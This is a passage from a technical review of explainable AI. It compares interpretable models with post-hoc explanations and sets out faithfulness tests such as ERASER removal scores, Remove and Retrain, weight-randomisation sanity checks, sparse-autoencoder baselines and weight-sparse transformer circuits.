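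"Stability" and its synonyms refer to several different requirements. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) first defines consistent explanations as stable across similar cases, and then as identical for the same model and input. A built-in explanation always meets the second definition if the model involves no randomness, but it can fail the first. For example, a decision tree gives different explanations for similar cases that fall on opposite sides of a split. The Dagstuhl participants illustrate stability with similar inputs that also receive the same output, which leaves room for the explanation to change when the decision changes. Stability across retrained models is more contentious. Several older lists include it, but Dembinsky and colleagues reject it as a general requirement because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

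In both approaches, whether a user can act on an explanation depends mostly on the inputs. Swamy and colleagues concede that nobody can act on the explanations one of their designs gives for breast-cancer data, because the features describe cell nuclei.

The criteria that mainly concern audits arise because the explanation method is separate from the model. One is sensitivity to the weights. If the explanations barely change when an auditor replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, they cannot have described what the network learned. A points system needs no such check, since its explanation consists of the weights. Another criterion is computing time. Swamy and colleagues complain that post-hoc explanations often take tens of minutes. This is true of methods that query the model many times, but gradient saliency takes only one extra pass through the network. Built-in designs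 shift the work to the developers, who do it once.

Auditors and designers use "coverage" to mean different things. For an auditor, it is the share of applicants for whom a method returns an explanation, so SHAP covers every applicant because it always returns a list. For a designer, it is the share of a prediction that the explained variables account for. If those variables contribute 42 points to an applicant's score of 60 and an unexplained part of the network adds the other 18, the coverage is 70%.

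Even high coverage means little if the model does not compute with the variables in the explanation. Researchers often look for such variables with probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. Madsen and colleagues report that probes have found these properties equally well in untrained networks. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network learned the property, let alone uses it. The designer of an interpretable model can force its predictions to pass through named variables, although those variables may still carry information that their names don't describe (concept leakage).

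### The cost in accuracy

A post-hoc method doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Constraining the model might, but Rudin (2019) disputes the common belief that it must, calling it a myth. Rudin argues that the difference is often small on well-prepared tabular data. Rudin also points out that analysts who can read their model notice faulty data and missing features, and that correcting these can improve accuracy more than a complicated method would.

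Rudin also argues that if many different models are nearly equally accurate on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In Rudin's example, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred factors. But rearrest is hard to predict by any method, so a complicated model has little room to do better. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a given dataset has a simple, accurate model, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

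Madsen and colleagues give the usual reply, which is that basic interpretable models, such as decision trees, cannot compete with large pretrained networks, and most firms lack the staff to develop better ones. They add that most research pursues only predictive performance, so researchers who build interpretable models are always catching up. This does not contradict Rudin, because a simple model may be possible in principle even if the firm that needs it has no one to build it.

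Recent results on tabular data suggest a small loss of accuracy. Eisenberg and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.1 percentage points, which is a useful measure because they compared their system with the strong opaque model it started from, not with another simple model. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. For a lender with a million applications, it would mean about 11,000 more errors if the average carried over. The fidelity penalty that Hammer and colleagues used barely reduced accuracy, but they tested it in a simulation whose true formula had only two inputs.

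For images, the most relevant recent evidence comes from models without built-in explanations. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many tasks. The study used sparse autoencoders to break each network's internal activity into separate features. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

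The clicks were most accurate for the larger of the two networks trained on labels, which scored 86 on a scale where 50 is chance. The four foundation models scored between 71 and 79.7. Colin and colleagues nevertheless deny that models must become less interpretable to become more capable, because they found no significant correlation between the models' interpretability scores and their performance on any of three tasks.

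Six models are too few to support that denial. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to count as significant under the test the study appears to use. All six correlations with image classification and segmentation were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, and a real trade-off might look like this in so small a sample. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero. DINOv3, whose training encourages features confined to small regions, is a more hopeful case. It is among the most capable of the six and scored 79.6, against 71 for its predecessor DINOv2, though the two may differ in other ways that matter. The study also measures only how readable ordinary networks are, not how much accuracy developers would lose by requiring readability.

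In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues go further than Rudin and call the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They argue that a model can satisfy their conditions and still be able to represent any function, and they report language models that match opaque equivalents. Such a result would show that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy, but not that this is usually the case. Their theory also allows a residual, a part of the model outside the ideal interpretable one. A residual can restore lost accuracy, but it reduces the explanation's coverage, since the prediction then depends partly on something the explanation leaves out.

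Their own example of the student also shows how requiring a model to be easy to follow can reduce its accuracy. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and all four combinations are equally common. A weighted sum with a cut-off can get at most three of the four right, so a model the student can follow reaches 75% accuracy, while an unrestricted one reaches 100%. If the designer adds a variable for "exactly one is on" and the student learns what it means, the model the student can follow also reaches 100%. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether designers can find such variables. The columns of a loan form already include many of them, but in a photograph somebody has to discover them.

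### Whether to design or to audit

Rudin, like Swamy and colleagues, wants developers to design for interpretability first, but favours models simple enough to read. Swamy and colleagues expect large pretrained networks to remain dominant and want neural networks with built-in explanations. They object to post-hoc methods mainly because studies covering more than 50 of them found that the methods disagree strongly and systematically. Asking experts to choose between the methods does not help, because experts tend to prefer explanations that match what they already believe.

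InterpretCC, one of the designs Swamy and colleagues propose, selects a few groups of features for each case and passes only those to specialised sub-networks. They describe its explanations as certain to be accurate, because the sub-networks cannot use anything else. This is true of the sub-networks but not necessarily of the whole model. In a loan model, for example, if the part that selects the groups reads the entire application form, an applicant's address could determine which sub-network scores her without appearing in the explanation.

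The case for auditing is that people already depend on models that nobody built to be explained. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin is a co-author, which suggests that the two camps' views are closer than their slogans. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review is about auditing, likewise say that an interpretable model may be preferable if it performs comparably. The two camps disagree mostly about cases where no comparable model exists, or where the organisation that needs one cannot build it.

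Madsen and colleagues reject the choice between the two. They would keep general-purpose networks and train them differently, either so that an explanation method becomes faithful or so that a test of faithfulness becomes valid. They list among the beliefs behind both approaches that predictive performance does not drop, so accuracy still has to be checked for each model. They also discuss models that explain themselves in words, but in 2024 they knew of no way to make those explanations faithful.

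Moshkovitz and colleagues think that researchers should settle what explanations are for before they produce more methods. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined an objective and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since only 88% of the 25 answers the researchers checked by hand matched their own. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat even stability and brevity as hypotheses, and keep them only if they help someone with a particular task. A regulator might need explanations that withstand small changes to the input, while a developer looking for a bug might care more about speed.

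Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about computer vision in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*. They consider the existing methods mature enough to compare models with, and want researchers to use them to find out whether newer models are becoming easier to understand. They also want the judges to be independent people who rely on a model, not experts confirming what they expect.

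The study of six vision transformers by Colin and colleagues shows both the promise of this plan and its main difficulty. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants chose which of two images activated a feature. They were right 83% of the time for a network called ResNet-50 and 80% of the time for a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues repeated the task with example images that revealed almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, apparently by eliminating the less likely image. Measured against these baselines, the transformer was the more interpretable of the two, because it scored 26.4 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own.

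## Testing whether explanations of a finished model are faithful

Auditors don't know which inputs mattered to a model, so they can't check an explanation directly. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew this would not need a method for estimating it. Auditors therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the input and watching the output, altering the model and watching the explanation, or setting an artificial problem with a known answer.

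### Removing words

Removal tests are the most direct of these. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define two removal scores for text in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

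Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words a model relied on should make it less confident. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the model should be nearly as confident with those words alone. (Some later papers reverse the sign.) Suppose a model classifies the review "The food was cold and bland" as negative. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "negative" (invented) |
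|---|---|
| The food was cold and bland | 0.95 |
| The food was and | 0.55 |
| cold bland | 0.90 |
| The food was and bland | 0.93 |
| cold | 0.80 |

An explanation that selects "cold" and "bland" has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, both good scores. An explanation that selects only "cold" has a comprehensiveness of just 0.02, because "bland" is enough to keep the probability high after "cold" is removed. "Cold" may well have influenced the model all the same, so low comprehensiveness can mean that the explanation left something out rather than that the words it named were irrelevant.

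Most attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the drops. They also score a random ranking for comparison. The table gives their results for film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against source texts) and e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Each cell shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

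| Ranking | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best scores in every column, but it has an advantage because it works by deleting words, much as the test does. Attention is hardly better than chance on FEVER, although on the film reviews it matched the words people had marked as evidence more closely than LIME did, which again shows the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) adds that even the words people mark may not score well, since both scores depend on the model as well as on the words.

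If the model is weak, the test may not distinguish an explanation method from a random ranking. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was only 0.43, and its confidence was so low that removing words could hardly reduce it. LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, and the random ranking's was −0.001.

### Inputs the model has never met

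No one would write "The food was and" as a review, so part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.55 may come from the odd text rather than the loss of two important words. This is the out-of-distribution problem, and Hooker and colleagues measured how large it can be for images.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. Roughly 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost reflected its unfamiliarity with the altered images.

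Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The auditor uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A better explanation method should produce a larger drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections. This required 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and five networks for each dataset.

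Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and none beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values as it works back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than chance. Both compute the gradient for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares and VarGrad takes the variance.

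Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, after retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one the method explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank's network relies on an applicant's postcode, and another field, such as the nearest branch, carries almost the same information. An explanation that names the postcode is true, but a network retrained without postcodes will use the branch instead and stay accurate, so the true explanation will get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing inputs in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last duplicate has gone, but this only helps if the ranking places the duplicates near the top.

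Retrained networks can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise. This may be one reason why some methods did worse than random removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of those two methods' advantage may come from the texture of their maps rather than their accuracy.

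Later variants mostly change what replaces the removed pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) attributes the development of one variant, Remove and Debias (ROAD), to problems with giving every removed pixel the same fixed value. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD as well. A more thorough remedy is to train the original model on masked inputs from the start, so that the model tested is also the model used. An auditor of a finished model cannot do that.

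### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test explanations by changing the network rather than the input. In one check, they replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the explanation after each step. In the other, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its explanations with those of one trained on the correct labels. If an explanation stays the same in either check, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

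Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark the regions that support a label. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Whether integrated gradients passed the test depended on whether the auditor kept the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label. A person could still make out the bird in the map after several layers had been scrambled. But when the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once.

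In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that explanations should depend on the weights but dispute that the check can rank methods. Their first objection concerns SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the maps before and after scrambling, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so a method that produced random dots would get an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may explain some of gradient saliency's success.

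Their other objection is that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the water behind a fish, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the water blank before and after scrambling. In ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, the class scores after scrambling one layer still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation of such a network should also stay partly the same. This argument is weaker when the auditor scrambles every layer, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then.

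### Planted answers

The third kind of audit uses a problem whose answer the auditor has chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that each contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so the auditor knows which object a correct map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this test, since its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Ordinary photographs often have only one prominent object, which a map may trace whether or not the network has learned anything, so the method's earlier failure was partly a result of the task.

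Planting an answer in the data does not guarantee that the model uses it. The artificial test that Hooker and colleagues used to validate Remove and Retrain illustrates this difficulty. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only retraining revealed that the ranking was bad.

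But all 16 inputs also contained a share of the same random noise, much larger than the signal. The best linear model subtracts the uninformative inputs from the informative ones to cancel this noise, so it relies on both, and removing the uninformative inputs damages it. The test with retraining was right about which inputs are informative in the data. However, an applicant who asks why the bank's network refused her wants to know what the model relied on, and the test without retraining was right about that.

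### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses both planted answers and random baselines to audit sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Its encoder determines which directions are active for a given input, and its decoder stores the directions.

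Korznikov and colleagues first created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each of four autoencoder designs a dictionary of exactly the right size. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true directions; one found only three. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions for each input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

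Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. They froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start ("soft-frozen"). They scored each version on reconstruction, on how well its single most relevant direction predicts a concept such as sentiment (probing), and on whether swapping active directions changes one fact in the model's output without changing others (editing). The results below are for one common design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

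| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe what activates each direction and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one, compared with 50% for guessing.

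Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is somewhat too strong. Their main figures use the best baseline for each score, 0.69 from the frozen decoder and 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline equals the trained version on every score. Across two models and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs of each version.

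The most successful baseline is also far from random. Its encoder is fully trained, and its decoder directions can turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. A decoder direction of length 1 can therefore have a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to it. A learned component of that size is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

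The audit is still convincing as a criticism of the scores, as Korznikov and colleagues intend. If a dictionary of fixed random directions gets 0.69 for probing, a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, some will line up with any given concept by chance. The planted test is also limited, since TopK's large advantage on artificial data disappeared on real activity, where its handicapped versions came as close to the trained one as those of the other designs.

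### Faithfulness over many cases

A removal test examines one explanation at a time. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) instead evaluates whether explanations fit the model's decisions across a population. Its first measure, consistency, is the probability that two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Its second, sufficiency, differs from the ERASER score of the same name. It is the probability that another case to which the stated reason applies gets the same prediction, even if that case's own explanation gives a different reason. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her debts exceed half her income, sufficiency is the share of all applicants with such debts whom it refused.

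In one example, Dasgupta and colleagues used a method called Anchors to explain a model's prediction that a person earns at most $50,000. Anchors produced a rule that applied to 7,438 people in the test data. The model made the same prediction for 7,049 of them, so the rule's sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter version of the rule scored 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 people.

SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores and a fixed constant add up to the model's output, so identical scores imply identical predictions. LIME does not guarantee this. However, perfect consistency is a modest achievement, since an "explanation" that merely repeated the decision would also have it.

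These measures are also hard to estimate unless the same explanations recur. When Dasgupta and colleagues estimated SHAP's consistency from a sample of census data, they got 0.02 instead of the true value of 1, because hardly any two people had exactly the same scores. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. The researchers also prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a method whose true consistency and sufficiency are 1 from one for which both are 0.5. A bank's reasons are therefore harder to check this way when they are tailored more closely to each applicant.

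### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more damaging result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

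A made-up case with one input shows the problem. Two networks score applicants on savings, with zero savings as the baseline. Both give 40 points for no savings and 60 points for $5,000, so completeness requires both attributions to be 20. In the first network, the score is still rising at $5,000. In the second, it reached 70 at $4,000 and is falling at $5,000. Saving a little more would raise the applicant's score under the first network and lower it under the second, even though the attributions are the same.

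The theorem generalises this. A user has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near a given input, for instance that it rises or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any rule that looks only at the attributions,

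specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with any chosen attribution, by varying how the model behaves elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The proof also requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image or a whole training set normally does.

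The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result matters less than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what one pixel does.

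Despite the theorem, gradients correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most methods give the right answer for linear models. SHAP attributions can also be correct as shares of the difference from a baseline, yet useless as advice about what to change.

An auditor can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to tell whether a group of ten features affects the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a loan form but not for all the pixels of a photograph.

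*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit for strongly correlated features. If two equally accurate models rank two such features in opposite orders, any single ranking used for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the features unordered. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the developer retrains.

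### When the scores disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus in early 2026 on which scores an audit should use, and the choice can decide the result. Binder and colleagues took the same kinds of method that Adebayo and colleagues had checked by scrambling and ran a removal test on them, covering parts of each image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation fails the scrambling check, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the removal test.

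Even comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which differ only in which words the auditor deletes, can rank two explanation methods in opposite orders. In the five ERASER datasets where DeYoung and colleagues used the stronger of their two language models, gradients always scored better than attention on comprehensiveness, but attention scored better on sufficiency in four of the five. Those four sufficiency differences were at most 0.015, so they may be noise. LIME ranked first on both scores in all five datasets, which suggests that removal tests agree on large differences but not on small ones.

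In the sparse autoencoder audit, Korznikov and colleagues also held the decoder directions progressively closer to their random starting points. The reconstruction score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Probing alone would barely have shown that the autoencoder had become less free to learn.

### What an audit can conclude

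Suppose an explanation ranks the age of an applicant's car as the most important entry, but the bank finds that deleting this entry barely changes her score. The explanation method may be wrong. Alternatively, the test may be misleading, because the value the bank filled in for it was close to the real one or because another field carries the same information. Or the network may be so poor that no entry changes its output much, as with the medical trial reports.

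An auditor can narrow down the cause of a poor score by changing one thing at a time. If several methods and a random ranking all get similar scores on the same network, the problem is more likely to be the test or the network. If one method does much worse than the rest and also fails on a model whose workings are known, the problem is probably the method.

A good score also applies only to one trained model and one way of intervening on it, and it can change when the bank applies the model to different people. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a census dataset into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.885. A bank that chose its explanation method on last year's applicants would have to test it again if this year's were noticeably richer or poorer. If an applicant only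 wants to know whether paying off a particular debt would get her the loan, the bank can change that entry and run the network again.

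## Building faithfulness into a model

A developer who has not yet trained a model has options that an auditor lacks. The developer can restrict the model's structure so that part of its calculation can serve as the explanation, or train one network to select the evidence and a second to decide from it. Training the model on incomplete inputs also makes it valid to test explanations by removing parts of the input. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations from "inherently interpretable" models to be tested for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc explanations, and several well-known designs have done badly on such tests.

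### Attention weights

The best-known dispute is over whether shading each word of a text by its attention weight shows the reason for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in two ways. They first compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. The weights agreed only weakly with either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. In many cases the output stayed nearly the same, both when they shuffled the weights and when they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals.

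*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which a model answers a question about a text where John and Sandra both travel to the garden. Moving the model's attention to John's destination, which the question was not about, hardly changed the output. The example is weaker than it looks because both destinations are the same word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to the summary in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they object that attention only has to provide an explanation, not the only possible one. They also trained new models that imitated the original model's predictions while attending to different words. Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace expect similar decisions to have similar explanations,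 whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, since two self-explaining neural networks can both compute x₁x₂ while one gives all the credit to x₁ and the other to x₂.

Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that a second possible explanation does not refute the first. But if shuffling the attention weights leaves the output unchanged, those particular weights did not determine it. A reader who took the most heavily shaded words as the reasons for that prediction would be misled.

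Deleting words tests the reader's conclusion more directly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that when Serrano and Smith did this in 2019, removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes changed the result drastically. Duplicates, such as "cold" and "bland" in the restaurant review, could explain the first finding but not the second.

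*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used models that classify a whole text at once. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about models that write text word by word. They also don't rule out that attention is informative in a particular model. The statute-prediction system in the 2025 paper uses attention over the sentences of a legal case, and its developers checked the weights by removing the top-ranked sentences and seeing whether the prediction changed, which is the kind of verification Jacovi and Goldberg ask for.

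### Networks with few connections

Attention is one readable step in an otherwise unreadable network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained every layer instead. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

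"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" aims for small circuits, meaning small parts of a network that can perform a task on their own. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the fewest neurons and channels that could still do it with all the others fixed at their average values. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss.

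The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the second indicates whether it is single or double. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number, which determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damages the model's performance on the task. They also used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict mistakes. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This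 successful prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than the small size of a circuit, because nobody had used the predicted behaviour to find the explanation.

But these were favourable cases. Gao and colleagues closely examined three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, so the researchers do not expect them to match the strongest models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team has begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translator between the two at each layer. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the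 type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark.

A more serious problem is that the search for small circuits can create behaviour as well as discover it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then tried a nonsense task that the model had never learned, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

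Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people were of opposite sexes in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's sex or by giving the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works on sentences with two men or two women, and the full model was right on 81% of these. Many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong on them, so they were using a rule that could not explain the model's success. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the extracted circuit.

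Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The search selects circuits only for small size and good performance, and Drori made it more aggressive by setting unused nodes to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages. A reply to Drori's post explains that a search over thousands of nodes can find a set whose removal has effects that happen to cancel out. The reply proposes removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. Gao and colleagues had warned that their removal test was an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

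Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules describing those places. To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. Doing so must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule may cover at most half of the text and must also work on text that the language model has not seen.

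Under the strictest version of this test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. Two of Drori's models with the same architecture give the most informative comparison, with 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, despite the problems with the circuits. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the test, and a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

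### Models that select their evidence

Select-then-predict models, like the review model that Camburu describes, restrict the input instead of the weights. A selector chooses words from the input, and a predictor cannot respond to any word the selector left out. This seems to guarantee that the selected words are the reasons for the prediction.

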